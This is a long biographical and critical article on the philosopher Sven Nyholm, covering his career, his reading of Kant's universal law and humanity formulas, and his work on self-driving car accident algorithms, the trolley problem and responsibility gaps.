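# Sven Nyholm: from Kant scholarship to the ethics of artificial intelligence

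## Career, posts and editorial work

Sven Nyholm is a moral philosopher who works mainly on the ethics of technology. Since 2023 he has been Professor of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at LMU Munich. He is also a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a research centre that LMU runs jointly with the Technical University of Munich. He started out as a scholar of Immanuel Kant. Kant thought morality has one supreme principle, the categorical imperative, which binds people whatever they want. Nyholm's doctoral dissertation and first book are about how two of Kant's statements of that principle fit together.

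He is better known for his later work. In 2016 he and Jilles Smids published a paper on accident algorithms, the programming that determines how a self-driving car behaves when a crash is unavoidable. Much of his writing since then concerns responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly responsible for it. He has also written about the credit that people may lose when machines do their work for them. That concern has reached a general audience. In March 2026, according to MCML, the online magazine Big Think featured him in an article on the hidden downsides of letting AI make life easier.

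### From Michigan to Munich

According to LMU Munich, Nyholm studied philosophy and music for a BA and practical philosophy, which includes ethics, for an MA between 2000 and 2005. He received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2012. The philosophy department's *2012 Placement News* lists his dissertation as *On the Universal Law and Humanity Formulas*, with Elizabeth Anderson and Sarah Buss as co-chairs.

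De Gruyter published a revised version of Nyholm's dissertation in 2015 as *Revisiting Kant's Universal Law and Humanity Formulas*. The title refers to two of Kant's statements of the categorical imperative. Under the universal law formula, people must act only on maxims, or principles of action, that they can also will to be universal laws. Under the humanity formula, they must treat the humanity in each person always as an end and never merely as a means. Nyholm connects the two through a third formula about laws of nature.

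The dissertation won a ProQuest Distinguished Dissertation Award, as the University of Michigan's *Michigan Philosophy News* (2013) reported. The award is Michigan's own prize, though it is named after ProQuest, a company that publishes dissertations. Under the current rules of the University of Michigan's *ProQuest Distinguished Dissertation Awards*, each department may nominate one dissertation a year. A faculty committee picks finalists, and the Michigan Society of Fellows chooses the winners. There are ten awards of $1,000, and the university selects from the winners its entries for a separate competition named after ProQuest and the Council of Graduate Schools. If the rules were similar in 2013, Nyholm's dissertation was his department's only nominee and was chosen over nominees from other departments.

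His first job was at the University of Cologne in Germany, where he worked from 2012 to 2015 as a *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, a research associate who also teaches, in practical philosophy. In 2015 he became an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, and in 2019 he moved to Utrecht University at the same rank. Utrecht made him an associate professor in 2022. In January 2023 the philosophy news site Daily Nous announced, in *Nyholm from Utrecht to LMU Munich* (2023), that he would take up the Munich professorship that summer.

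### How his subjects moved, and with whom he wrote

Nyholm worked on Kant in Ann Arbor and Cologne and on machines from Eindhoven onwards, but he was already writing about medical technology by the time he joined the technical university. 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of the Dutch universities of technology, kept a list of his publications during his years in the Netherlands. The entries from around 2015 include the Kant book, an article on the universal law formula, and papers on love enhancement (the use of drugs or other biomedical means to strengthen the attachment between partners), on enhancing motivation, and on the "medicalization" of love. He had also tried experimental philosophy, which studies people's ordinary concepts with the methods of psychology, in a chapter on happiness written with Jonathan Phillips and Shen-Yi Liao.

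Nyholm next wrote with Elizabeth O'Neill about deep brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes in a patient's brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some patients' personalities seem to change, and the two wrote about what this means for continuity over time and for the idea of a "true self". The accident-algorithm paper dates from the same period, and self-driving cars and robots soon became the subject of most of his publications. He also continued to write about Kant. His article on humanity as an end in itself appeared at about the same time as the paper on cars, and in a later one in *Kantian Review* he asked whether people always act on maxims.

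Since moving to Munich, Nyholm has written almost entirely about AI or robots. The publications listed in MCML's *Research Group Sven Nyholm* run from September 2023 to October 2026 and cover topics including opaque AI systems in healthcare, AI assistants that act on a user's behalf, the definition of AI, and AI that runs on analog hardware. He still pursues some older interests. For example, he first asked what counts as a loving relationship when writing about drugs, then returned to the question in papers about robots and in a 2025 article on whether chatbots can preserve people's relationships with the dead.

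Many of these papers are co-written, and a few co-authors recur. Stephen Campbell finished his doctorate in the same Michigan department in 2012, with a dissertation on prudential value, or what makes a life good for the person who lives it. He and Nyholm wrote *Anti-Meaning and Why It Matters* (2015), about the negative counterpart of meaning in life, and ten years later they were still publishing together, on chatbots and the dead. With Lily Frank, a philosopher of technology, Nyholm asked whether mutual love with a robot is possible, whether a robot could consent to sex, and whether companies may design sex robots that appear to love their owners. John Danaher, a legal philosopher who co-edited the collection *Robot Sex*, wrote with Nyholm about "quantified relationships", in which couples use technology to track their life together. Brian Earp, who works between philosophy, psychology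 and bioethics, was that paper's third author and has since become one of Nyholm's main collaborators on generative AI. In 2023, he and Nyholm were part of the group that proposed the credit-blame asymmetry, the claim that users of generative AI can deserve full blame for bad output but less credit for good output. They also co-wrote a 2026 paper, with more than twenty authors, aimed at an international consensus on digital duplicates, AI systems made to imitate a particular living or dead person.

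### Robots in the warehouse

From April 2018 to January 2021, Nyholm and two organisational psychologists at Eindhoven, Pascale Le Blanc and Sonja Rispens, studied people who work beside robots in logistics warehouses. The Dutch Research Council funded the project through its programme for responsible innovation. The postdoctoral researchers were Jilles Smids, Nyholm's co-author on self-driving cars, who worked on the philosophy, and Hannah Berkers, who worked on the psychology.

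The researchers asked how warehouses could bring in robots without damaging workers' well-being or their sense that their work has meaning. According to Eindhoven University of Technology's description of the project, they hypothesised that workers would fare best if they kept a sense of "ownership", defined as control and responsibility, if they understood how the robots worked and why the firm had brought them in, and if they felt that they were working with the robots instead of under or against them. To examine this, the researchers planned to combine theories of meaningful work from ethics and psychology with job analyses, interviews and questionnaires among employees of three organisations that already used robots. They promised a theoretical framework of the human factors that matter and a practical roadmap for monitoring them, and planned to present both to the participating organisations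 at a seminar.

The project's outlook was fairly friendly to business. The partners in Eindhoven University of Technology's *Working with or against the machine?* include Vanderlande Industries, which builds warehouse automation, and Ingram Micro, which distributes technology products. The project's description is written on the assumption that robots are in the workplace to stay, and one of the project's aims is to make workers "embrace rather than resist" them. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether such a project was free to conclude that some warehouse robots should not be used.

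The philosophical papers from the collaboration are less accommodating than this might suggest. In a 2020 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Smids, Nyholm and Berkers treated robots as both a threat to meaningful work and an opportunity for it. In 2023 all five researchers argued in *The Journal of Ethics* that employers have a duty of beneficence (a duty to do good to others) to design meaningful jobs, using logistics warehouses as their case study. On this view, a worker who resists a badly designed robotic workplace is responding to a failure by the employer, which better communication about the robots would not by itself fix.

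### Editor and textbook author

Sources give different titles for Nyholm's role at the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The journal announced his appointment as "Area Editor for Ethics of A.I.", the contributor notes in one of his books list him as "Ethics of AI Section Editor", and LMU Munich calls him a co-editor. The journal's title is preferable because "co-editor" could suggest that he shares the top post with Behnam Taebi, the editor-in-chief.

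As area editor, Nyholm oversees the screening of submissions on the ethics of AI, within the journal's normal peer review. He also gives guidance on proposals for themed collections and advises Taebi on the performance and responsibilities of the area's associate editors. This gives him influence over what the journal publishes about AI, though not over its policy as a whole. The journal covers topics from research misconduct to energy ethics, has been fully open access since January 2024, and had about 946,500 downloads in 2025. Before he became an editor there, it had published his article on attributing agency to automated systems and another, with Smids, on whether a robot can be a good colleague.

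Two of his books are for students at least as much as for specialists. Wiley-Blackwell published *This Is Technology Ethics: An Introduction* in 2023, and 4TU, the federation to which the Dutch ethics centre belongs, counts it as his third book. It covers the ethics of technology in general, whereas the earlier *Humans and Robots* (2020) is a more specialised study of how people interact with robots. His fourth book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Nyholm, 2026), is narrower again and returns to old questions about responsibility, consciousness and meaning in life as AI now raises them. Hackett published it in March 2026, although LMU Munich's profile of him still describes it as work in progress.

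Nyholm's other teaching book is an edited volume, *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Wiley published in January 2026. He edited it with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and John Zerilli, a philosopher and legal scholar at King's College London. It belongs to the series Contemporary Debates in Philosophy, which commissions pairs of essays from opposing sides of a question. Its 29 chapters, in eight sections, cover topics including fairness, privacy, the future of work, the moral status of machines and the governance of AI. Most of the contributors are philosophers, but the editors also recruited computer scientists, lawyers, a statistician and an ethicist from the AI company Hugging Face, reasoning that philosophers are no longer the only people working in the field.

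Nyholm wrote the opening chapter, on whether to define AI in terms of agency, and Luciano Floridi of Yale University replied to the same question. The editors' introduction gives a simple functional definition, on which a technology has artificial intelligence if it can perform or take over tasks that human beings use their intelligence to perform, regardless of how it works. Philosophers usually associate agency with more than this, namely the ability to make decisions and to reason about what to do. Nyholm regards it as an open question whether any AI system is an agent in such a sense, and he argues that a definition of AI is the wrong place to settle it.

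Floridi thinks AI is a new kind of agency that involves nothing comparable to humanlike intelligence, and that this separation of agency from intelligence is a large part of what makes AI philosophically interesting. His position is closer to Nyholm's than it looks, because his notion of agency requires much less than the kind Nyholm has in mind. Nyholm could accept that many systems are agents in Floridi's thin sense and still object to the definition. A program that finds patterns in medical scans is plainly AI on the functional account, but calling it an agent adds little to the description and encourages people to credit it with decisions.

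The debate format works less well elsewhere in the book. Its eight sections are divided into sixteen parts, each on a topic or question. Eleven parts have two chapters, one has three, and four have only one and so contain no debate, including those on the environmental costs of AI and the view of AI from the poorer majority of the world. In some of the pairs, the contributors also agree more than they differ. Emily Sullivan and David Danks both doubt the value of "explainable AI", the attempt to make systems give reasons for their outputs, and nobody in the book defends it. Fabio Tollon and Shannon Vallor argue that worries about responsibility gaps are overblown, since people can be responsible for what a machine does much as a commander is for what soldiers do. Nyholm has written a good deal on these gaps, but no chapter in the book argues for taking them seriously.

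The best exchanges are between authors with incompatible views, and a teacher could assign either of these two as it stands. In the first, Anuj Puri argues that groups should have their own right to privacy, in addition to their members' rights, because machine learning sorts people into groups. Zerilli accepts group rights in principle but thinks their chief defenders have not made the case. In the second, Parisa Moosavi treats sentience, the capacity to feel, as central to whether an AI system could deserve moral consideration, and she doubts that any will. John-Stewart Gordon holds that intelligence and rationality would be enough.

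The editors knew that a book of this kind might date quickly, but they argue that the technology changes faster than the ethical questions. In 1949 the neurologist Geoffrey Jefferson was already worried that people would treat a machine as human if its text sounded human. Alan Turing discussed the loss of control over thinking machines in 1951, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener stated an early version of the value alignment problem, which is how to make machines act in line with human values. The argument is persuasive for the topics they name, but it does less to excuse the book's omissions. Autonomous weapons, for example, have no chapter, although philosophers have argued about them for many years.

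## The Kant book and its main argument

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), his best-known book on ethics, Kant points out that most practical advice depends on what a person wants. Someone who wants to become a pianist ought to practise, for example, but others can ignore that advice. The categorical imperative applies to people whatever they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, it takes the form of a command because human desires can lead people to act against it. A "holy" will, if there is one, would follow the same law without feeling any constraint.

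The categorical imperative applies first of all to maxims. On the usual account, a maxim has three parts: an action, its circumstances, and the end it serves. An example is "When I am short of money, I will make a promise I do not intend to keep, in order to get a loan." To apply the universal law formula, a person asks whether they could will their maxim as a law for everyone. In the humanity formula, "humanity" usually means people's distinctive capacities for rational choice. The formula forbids treating people merely as means, but it allows some uses of them. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of transport, for example, but on terms the driver can agree to.

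Kant says that these are two statements of one law, which is puzzling, since the universal law formula seems to be about consistency and the humanity formula about the value of persons. In *Kant's universal law formula revisited* (*Metaphilosophy*, 2015), Nyholm observes that Kantians are increasingly giving up the universal law formula and keeping the humanity formula. They think that the universal law formula faces decisive objections, that the two are not equivalent, and that only the humanity formula reliably leads to acceptable conclusions about what to do.

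The book discusses seven objections to the universal law formula. Jelena Govedarica's 2016 review traces them to the British philosopher Derek Parfit and several prominent Kantians. Some objections claim that the formula permits killing for convenience, and others that it forbids harmless things such as moving to Iceland, presumably because the island could not hold everyone. Another problem concerns an egoist whose maxim is to do whatever benefits himself. He cannot will that everyone live that way, so if it is always wrong to act on such a maxim, he acts wrongly even when he saves a drowning child. Hoesch and Sticker report in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* that Parfit proposed asking whether people could will certain types of action as a universal law, instead of evaluating maxims.

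### How Nyholm joins the two formulas

In *Revisiting Kant's Universal Law and Humanity Formulas* (2015), Nyholm replies that the critics have misread Kant. He blames misleading translations, selective use of Kant's examples, and inattention to Kant's unusual definitions of his terms.

Nyholm reserves the word "maxim" for the basic principles by which a person guides their choices, whereas critics tend to count almost any plan as a maxim. He developed the idea in *Do we Always Act on Maxims?* (2017), where he argues that acting on maxims is an ideal that people would meet if reason fully controlled their decisions. A plan to move to Iceland is not a maxim in this sense, so the universal law formula does not apply to it directly.

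The other term is "nature". Kant also gives a law of nature formula, under which people must act as if their maxims were to become universal laws of nature through their will. Most readers take this to mean something like a law of physics. They imagine a world in which everyone acts on the maxim automatically, then look for a contradiction. Nyholm's alternative has three steps, which Samuel Kahn (2019), in *Defending the traditional interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature*, sets out before criticising them:

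1. The "nature" of a thing is its constitution, or what makes it the kind of thing it is. People should therefore act only on maxims that could serve as laws for beings with their constitution.
2. Human nature has two distinctive features. Human beings can govern themselves by a law, and they want to be happy.
3. A maxim is therefore fit to be a universal law only if everyone could fully realise both features under it, being autonomous (governed by their own reason) and happy.

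Nyholm claims only that happiness must be possible for everyone under such principles, assuming the universe cooperates with the ends of morality. He does not claim that people who follow the principles will be happy, so an honest person who falls ill and is miserable is not a counterexample.

This is also how he makes the two formulas equivalent. On his reading, the "humanity" in the humanity formula is this same twofold human nature, and the book's introduction is accordingly titled "The Human Nature Formula". As Govedarica explains the argument, if someone acts only on maxims under which everyone could fully realise that nature, realising humanity is her most general purpose, and her other purposes have to fit around it. She then treats the humanity in each person as an end. Someone who instead pursues his own happiness on principles that leave no room for other people's autonomy or happiness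 treats them merely as means.

Nyholm's argument relies on a broader idea of humanity than the usual one, because he needs happiness to be part of what the formula protects. On the narrower definition, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, humanity consists only of rational capacities and does not include the wish for happiness, though respect for people's capacity to set ends may still require others to help with those ends. Readers who find the narrower definition in Kant will not accept this argument for the equivalence.

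### The lying promise on two readings

Suppose a man who needs money promises to repay a loan, knowing that he will not. On the standard reading, he should imagine a world in which everyone in his position does the same by natural necessity, and everyone knows this. Nobody there would accept a promise, so the practice of promising could never arise. But his plan depends on that practice. His maxim fails because he is trying to conceive of a world that both contains promises and cannot contain them.

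Kantians disagree about where the contradiction lies. The Harvard philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished three views, which Kahn explains with the same example. On the logical view, the action becomes impossible because there are no promises to make. On the practical view, which Korsgaard prefers, the man's purpose becomes impossible because a lying promise no longer gets him money. On the teleological view, the maxim could not be a law in a system of nature organised around purposes.

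Nyholm's test, as reconstructed here for this case, is instead whether everyone could be both autonomous and happy if the general principle behind the man's plan were a law. That principle is something like putting his own advantage before honesty whenever he is in need. The lender could not properly govern herself, because her decision rests on a falsehood that the borrower chose for her, and everyone else would be exposed to the same treatment. Many people would also be unable to achieve happiness, since most human plans depend on trust. The maxim fails because the lie bypasses the lender's reason and uses her for an end she had no chance to reject, which are reasons a defender of the humanity formula would also give.

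This approach has the advantage of dealing easily with violence. Killing, unlike promising, doesn't need a convention, so a man can kill a rival even in a world where everyone kills their rivals. Defenders of the logical view therefore struggle to find a contradiction in killing, which was one of Korsgaard's reasons for preferring the practical view. Killing clearly fails Nyholm's test, because the dead can neither govern themselves nor be happy.

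However, *Maxims and the Role of Moral Principles* (2021), a paper from the 13th International Kant Congress, questions why anyone would still need to imagine the maxim as a universal law on Nyholm's account. It argues that if only broad principles count as maxims, some are plainly permissible and others are so vague that people must first work out what their central terms mean. Universalising them helps in neither case. The objection seems right about the lying promise, where the wrong to the lender is visible without any thought experiment. It is less convincing about a maxim of never helping anyone. One person's refusal to help might leave everybody else's prospects much as they were, but universalising the maxim shows that if everyone refused, people in serious need could not be happy.

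### Agency and the value of a good will

Nyholm gives a constitutivist answer to the question of why anyone should care whether their principles could be laws for human nature. Constitutivist views derive moral principles from what it is to be an agent. He hopes that this approach will give moral philosophers an alternative to relying on their intuitions about cases. The American philosopher T.M. Scanlon has called the usual method, in which philosophers adjust principles and judgments until the two agree, the only defensible one. Nyholm shares some of the scepticism about intuitions, partly because people's intuitions differ. He does not conclude that this undermines moral reasoning as a whole, since he thinks Kant's theory may offer another method.

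He takes much of this from Korsgaard. She defends a "constitutional model", on which an action comes from the whole person, much as a law comes from a city with a just constitution. She rejects the "combat model", on which an action is the outcome of a struggle between desires. She thinks people constitute themselves by making laws for themselves, and do it well only if they choose principles they could will for every rational being. In *Revisiting Kant's Universal Law and Humanity Formulas*, Nyholm takes her to mean that people must follow the moral law in order to count as acting at all.

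Nyholm thinks this is stricter than Kant's own view. Kant presents the moral law to human beings as an imperative because they can act without following it. A man who calmly organises his life around his own happiness is not a slave to impulse and is free in a way that animals are not. Nyholm places such people on a continuum from full autonomy, in which the person's own practical reason rules, to the complete loss of agency to irresistible impulses. The moral law is the constitutive principle of full autonomy only.

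The difference from Korsgaard may be smaller than this suggests. In a passage Nyholm quotes, she says her model shows which actions are "most truly actions", which sounds like a matter of degree. His version is easier to square with the ordinary thought that wrongdoers really act and deserve blame, but it also weakens the original argument somewhat. If acting at all required the moral law, nobody who acts could coherently reject it. On Nyholm's version only full autonomy requires it, so the contented egoist can ask why he should want to be fully autonomous, and Nyholm needs a further argument to answer him.

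Nyholm also disagrees about value with Korsgaard and with Allen Wood, another leading American Kantian. Both think the humanity formula expresses a commitment to the value of humanity itself. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard returns to her reconstruction of the argument, first published in 1986. Roughly, it starts with the idea that rational beings cannot decide to pursue an end unless they regard it as good. They treat their choices as the source of that goodness, so they must value their own capacity to choose, and then the same capacity in others.

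Nyholm argues that only a good will has absolute value for Kant. A good will is one committed above all to doing what morality requires, and Kant says near the start of the *Groundwork* that nothing else is good without qualification. Humanity then has absolute value only derivatively, through its connection with the capacity for morality. In *On Kant's idea of humanity as an end in itself* (2016), Nyholm adds that readings like Korsgaard's and Wood's make it hard to see how the formulas could be equivalent, since the universal law formula does not seem to assert any such value. In the book, he also finds that their reconstructions do not match the reasons Kant gives in later works.

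If humanity matters only because of its connection with a good will, cruel people may seem to have less claim to respect, a view Kant did not hold. Nyholm can reply that cruel people still have the capacity for morality, even if they do not use it. But in a sentence that Govedarica quotes from the book, Nyholm describes this capacity as "the possession of a good will", which blurs the distinction he needs between the capacity to be moral and the commitment that cruel people lack.

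### The reply to Parfit and Scanlon

Parfit and Scanlon object to the humanity formula as a test of which actions are permissible. Suppose a man who cares about nobody pays for his coffee only because stealing it would be too much trouble. He regards the person serving him as a mere tool, but he does nothing wrong by paying. If the formula made permissibility depend on his attitude, it would wrongly count his paying as impermissible.

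Nyholm's response relies on Kant's distinction between legality and morality. An action has legality if it accords with the moral law, whatever the motive, and it has morality only if the person does it out of respect for that law. Permissibility requires only legality. The man's payment is compatible with treating the server as an end, so it is permissible, but he deserves no moral credit for it. Nyholm examines Kant's examples of suicide, neglected talents, help for others and the lying promise, and concludes that Kant was also concerned with morality in them. On this view, Parfit and Scanlon judged a principle that is mostly about virtue as if it were a rule about permissible acts.

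The distinction also helps with the egoist who saves a drowning child. His rescue accords with the moral law, though his reason for it is poor. But Nyholm concedes to the critics in his reply that attitudes do not determine whether an act is permissible. A Kantian still has to know which acts are incompatible with treating people as ends, and that depends on the account of human nature.

### Kahn's objection

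Kahn, who defends the traditional readings, thinks Nyholm's account fails when it makes happiness a condition. For Kant, moral laws are the laws of autonomy, so a world in which everyone follows the laws of autonomy is already one in which everyone follows the moral law, without any further condition about happiness. If a maxim passed the test of autonomy but failed the test of happiness, Nyholm would have to say that a law of autonomy was not a moral law, which contradicts Kant. If this could never happen, the happiness test would be redundant.

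Neither condition could be met without the other if morality and happiness were connected analytically, meaning that the idea of a moral life already contained the idea of a happy one. Kahn considers this defence, but Kant repeatedly denies that the connection is analytic. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he says that any connection between morality and happiness must be synthetic, which means that analysing the concepts alone cannot establish it. Kahn concludes that Nyholm's interpretation cannot be correct.

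The best answer available from the book, though it is a reconstruction and not Nyholm's own reply, is that his condition is weaker than the connection Kant denies. He requires only that everyone could be both virtuous and happy if the universe were favourable, which does not imply that virtue contains happiness or brings it about. Happiness also does not have to be a second test, because human beings who make laws for themselves need something to make laws about, and the wish for happiness supplies much of it. Kant himself appeals to this wish when he argues for a duty to help others. A defender of Nyholm could accept that moral laws are the laws of autonomy and add that nobody can work out those laws for beings who necessarily want to be happy without considering happiness.

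In the last part of the book, Nyholm argues that the highest good for human beings combines virtue with happiness, and that they should pursue their own happiness only on maxims fit to be universal laws. He criticises Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill for saying that the purpose of the humanity formula is to protect only agency, because this leaves out half of human nature.

But the answer works only if "autonomy" in the test means something less than obedience to the moral law. Otherwise a person would need to know the moral law before asking whether everyone could be autonomous under a maxim, and the test would be circular. The lying promise example suggests a weaker sense, in which people are autonomous if they can make decisions with their own reason. However, Nyholm also uses the word to mean full self-government under the moral law. Kahn's objection is therefore a serious problem for the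 test as stated, but a more careful version might survive it.

In his notes, Kahn raises two further problems. The first is that people have particular inclinations that can conflict with their happiness, so human nature has more than the two sources of motivation Nyholm lists. Kant's example is a man with gout who chooses to enjoy himself now and suffer later. The second problem concerns the word "nature" and may be more serious, because the whole argument starts there. Kant's term is the compound *Naturgesetz*, "law of nature", which he uses regularly elsewhere. Kahn thinks it is better to look at how Kant uses the compound than to interpret "nature" separately, and that this favours the ordinary causal meaning. The *Groundwork* partly supports both readings. Just before stating the law of nature formula, Kant mentions nature in its formal sense, as Nyholm's reading needs, but he explains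 it by reference to laws under which effects take place.

### Humanity and humanlike robots

Nyholm returned to the humanity formula in *Humans and Robots* (2020). In a chapter on whether robots could have moral status or rights, he suggests that people may have to treat some robots respectfully out of respect for humanity. According to Martin Sand's review *Sven Nyholm: Humans and Robots* (2020), Nyholm does not base this on anything owed to the robots themselves, and elsewhere in the book he denies that they have humanlike minds. For example, someone who beats a humanlike robot for fun may show contempt for the humanity it imitates, even though the robot itself is not wronged.

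Nyholm states the suggestion cautiously, writing in the sentence Sand quotes that the formula "could" require people to treat existing or near-future robots "with some degree of respect and dignity". Sand asks whether it actually does, and finds no definite answer in the chapter. He also complains that the chapter gives readers who are not Kantians no reason to accept the formula. Nyholm gives one in his 2015 book, where he argues that the moral law is the principle of fully autonomous agency. Even a reader who accepted that argument would need another argument about robots, because a machine that neither governs itself nor wants to be happy lacks both features that make up human nature on Nyholm's account.

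## Self-driving cars, robots and responsibility

Nyholm's best-known work on machines is about self-driving cars. These cars will sometimes be unable to avoid a crash, because they are too heavy and fast to always stop for a pedestrian or driver who suddenly changes direction. Handing control back to the people inside often doesn't help, since they take too long to react. Somebody therefore has to write an accident algorithm in advance. In the mid-2010s, several philosophers, psychologists and journalists thought the trolley problem was a good model for this task.

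### The trolley comparison

The trolley problem comes from two thought experiments. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think the bystander may do this. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, which most people think is wrong. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, so the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson saw the problem as how to explain why the judgments differ.

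In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a crash that resembles the trolley problem. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, the passengers will die. If it swerves onto the pavement, it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. But Nyholm and Smids argue that programming a car for such a crash differs from the trolley problem in three ways.

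One difference is that the bystander chooses alone and on the spot, knowing little more than how many lives are at stake, while the people who program cars plan for situations that may never arise and can consider anything they find relevant. Nyholm and Smids also think that engineers, lawyers, ethicists, manufacturers and ordinary citizens should negotiate the plan together. They oppose letting each owner choose an algorithm, because a mixture of algorithms on the road would make coordination harder and driving less safe.

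*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts an episode that shows why a manufacturer cannot easily decide alone how its cars should act in accidents. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Surveys suggested that buyers would like this, since people wanted their own cars to protect them but other people's cars to minimise overall harm. After an outcry, von Hugo took the statement back.

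The next difference Nyholm and Smids identify concerns responsibility. Students often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man off the footbridge, and their teachers usually tell them to ignore the question. The Kantian scholar Allen Wood objects that this leaves out what matters most in real life, where the law forbids bystanders to touch railway switches and holds them responsible if they do. Nyholm and Smids think ignoring legal responsibility can be acceptable in pure theory. But a society that allows self-driving cars on its roads has to decide who must make them safe and who will be held responsible for a crash.

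The last difference is that outcomes in trolley cases are certain, so these cases do not call for judgments about risk. In the truck example, the car can only estimate the truck's speed and weight, and the truck driver might still brake or steer back. The passengers' chances depend on their age, health and seat belts, and the pedestrian might step out of the way. Many people would refuse to swerve if the pedestrian were certain to die but might accept a 1% risk of killing him to save five people.

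### What survives Keeling's defence

Some critics of the comparison say trolley-like crashes will hardly ever happen. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will also have too little control to choose between victims. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that the cases would still be relevant even if such crashes were that rare. No real gas satisfies the assumptions of the ideal gas law, but physicists still use the law to learn about real gases. Similarly, philosophers use simplified cases to find out which features of an act matter morally.

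In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving car could save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist, which would kill him. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do this. Most people would presumably say that it may brake instead, which suggests a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

Keeling's answer on risk uses standard decision theory, in which the value of an act depends on how good its outcome would be in each possible state of the world, and on how likely each state is:

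expected utility of an act = sum over possible worlds of (credence in that world × utility of the outcome there)

Keeling says that trolley cases help with the utilities and were never meant to supply the credences. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in the truck example staying on course carries a 90% chance that all five passengers die, an expected loss of 4.5 lives, and that swerving would certainly save them. Suppose also that killing a bystander is ten times as bad as allowing a passenger to die. If the pedestrian is certain to die, the expected harm of swerving is equivalent to 10 passenger deaths, so the car should stay on course. If his risk of death is 10%, the expected harm falls to 1 and the car should swerve. The two options are equally bad when his risk is 45%. Trolley cases are meant to reveal weights like this factor of ten, without which swerving would be better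 at any level of risk.

This is a good reply to the claim that reasoning about risk is a different subject. But it does not settle whether exposing someone to a risk is wrong in itself, even if no harm follows. Nyholm and Smids list this among the hard questions. Keeling's model could include such a wrong as part of an outcome, but a trolley case whose outcomes are certain cannot show how much weight that wrong should have.

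The difference over responsibility also partly remains. A philosopher can easily add to a thought experiment that one person caused the danger by driving recklessly, and then ask whether that person should bear more of the risk. It is harder to include the question of who is held responsible after a crash, because that depends on contracts, laws and the roles of people who were not at the scene.

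Keeling's objections do least to weaken the point about who decides. He accepts that the values in a car's software need broad public acceptance, and he wants philosophers to inform a design process that also includes engineers and other stakeholders. He also concedes that trolley cases make poor crash instructions, since a car will rarely have information about how many people are involved, and engineers tend to use learning systems without explicit moral rules. So he and Nyholm disagree less about how to program a car than about how much the trolley literature can contribute.

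Nyholm has since moved towards him. In 2016 he and Smids doubted that this literature was a particularly good place to look for guidance. By 2023, Nyholm recommended the comparison as one method among several and said that some of the arguments for it were surely sound. He also argues that the comparison is at least indirectly useful, because listing the differences shows what matters about real crashes. This is true, but it is a weak defence because almost any imperfect analogy is useful in this way.

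### Responsibility gaps and grades of agency

Nyholm's work on responsibility gaps responds to an older debate. Andreas Matthias described such a gap in 2004 for machines that learn and so change their own rules of operation after leaving the factory. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. In his view, the programmers cannot fully predict or control what the weapon will do, and the commanding officer's orders do not fully determine it. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. John Danaher later added the "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

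Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that these worries rest on a mistaken view of the machine. He first argues that unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even if they could not predict that harm. He thinks a gap would arise only if the machine acted on its own in some significant sense.

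He therefore distinguishes several grades of agency according to what an agent can do. The table shows which grades he attributes to a self-driving car, a small child and an adult. The car's abilities are limited to traffic.

| Grade of agency | What it involves | Car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing goals in response to the surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Pursuing goals within rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
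| Supervised and deferential | Following rules under an authority who can stop the agent or take over | Yes | Yes | Yes, but adults can also act unsupervised |
| Responsible | Understanding criticism, and defending or changing one's conduct in response | No | No | Yes |

A child can act individually, for example by playing with toys while a parent watches. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and then checks the work, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, because the child is serving the parent's goal. A self-driving car's agency is always collaborative, because its user chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers set its safety standards, and somebody can stop it or change how it works.

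Nyholm illustrates who is responsible in this kind of collaboration by imagining an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, and only the adult is a fully responsible agent. People would blame the adult. Nyholm thinks that the humans who initiate, supervise and manage a robot's work are responsible for it in the same way. He also applies this to military robots, for which commanding officers and engineers might be responsible. There could be a gap in responsibility if a robot appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere, or if people completely lost control of one, but he does not think current cars and weapons are like that.

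### One crash and the driverless taxi

In May 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a white truck that its sensors had failed to distinguish from a bright sky, and the man in the car died. Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible", but also promised to improve the sensors. A few months earlier, a Google test car had hit a bus in California, and Google had accepted some responsibility.

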